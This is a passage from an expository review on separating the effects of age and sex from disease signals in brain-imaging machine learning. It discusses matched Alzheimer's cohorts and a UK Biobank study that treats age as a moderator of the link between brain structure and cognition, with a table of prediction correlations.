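Kurian and colleagues tested the penalty only on chest X-rays. In brain scans, part of the trend would come from overlap between healthy and diseased brains, since a healthy old brain looks more like one with Alzheimer's disease than a healthy young brain does. A network could keep false alarms equally common at all ages only by using a lower size cutoff for older people, which would require it to estimate their age. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (Petersen, Ferrante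 and colleagues, 2023) similarly argues that a model may need to take a demographic attribute into account to produce features unrelated to it.

### Learning about the disorder

Research into a disorder needs to exclude the influence of age and sex most strictly. Autism is more common among boys, so a classifier that recognised boys would have some predictive value in almost any population, but it would reveal nothing about autism in the brain. Researchers who claim to have found a brain sign of a disorder have to show a difference between patients and controls of the same age and sex, even when the disorder really is linked to age or sex.

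In *Disentangling Alzheimer's disease neurodegeneration from typical brain ageing using machine learning*, Hwang, Abdulkadir and colleagues (2022) trained models on 718 patients and 718 controls matched on age and sex, then on groups selected by molecular markers as well as clinical diagnosis. According to Garcia Condado and colleagues, the stricter selection gave more specific patterns for ageing and for Alzheimer's disease, with less overlap between the regions involved.

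Even after such exclusion, age may matter as a moderator, a variable that changes how two others are related. Griffin, Gohil and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in 25,170 UK Biobank participants aged 47 to 83, in *The role of age in the relationship between brain structure and cognition*. They used a penalised linear regression to predict a combined score on cognitive tests from 1,439 measurements of brain structure. First they regressed age, sex, head size and many other covariates out of both the measurements and the scores. Then they split the participants at the median age and trained the model on the younger half, the older half or a mixture, using the same number of participants each time. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual scores.

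| Trained on | Tested on younger half | Tested on older half |
|---|---|---|
| Younger half | 0.100 | 0.099 |
| Older half | 0.070 | 0.090 |
| Mixed ages | 0.089 | 0.091 |

Models trained on younger people worked equally well for older people, but models trained on older people did not work as well for younger people. All the predictions were weak, since a correlation of 0.10 accounts for 1% of the variation in scores.

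Griffin and colleagues conclude that age should count as a moderator. Their best evidence is an analysis that related each measurement to cognition separately in four age groups. No single measurement differed significantly between the groups, but taken together the relationships in the youngest and oldest groups differed from the rest by more than chance would explain. The asymmetry in the table is weaker evidence. The model trained on younger people predicted older people's scores better than the model trained on older people did (0.099 against 0.090), which is the opposite of what we would expect if older people had a pattern of their own. Griffin and colleagues suggest that the data from older people are noisier or more varied, perhaps because of other illnesses, and models trained on those data did need a stronger penalty on their weights.

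They recommend choosing between separate and pooled models based on whom the model is for, and prefer pooling when the age range is mixed or uncertain. Their models predicted cognition rather than a disorder, and a classifier for patients would have far fewer people in each age group to learn a separate pattern from.
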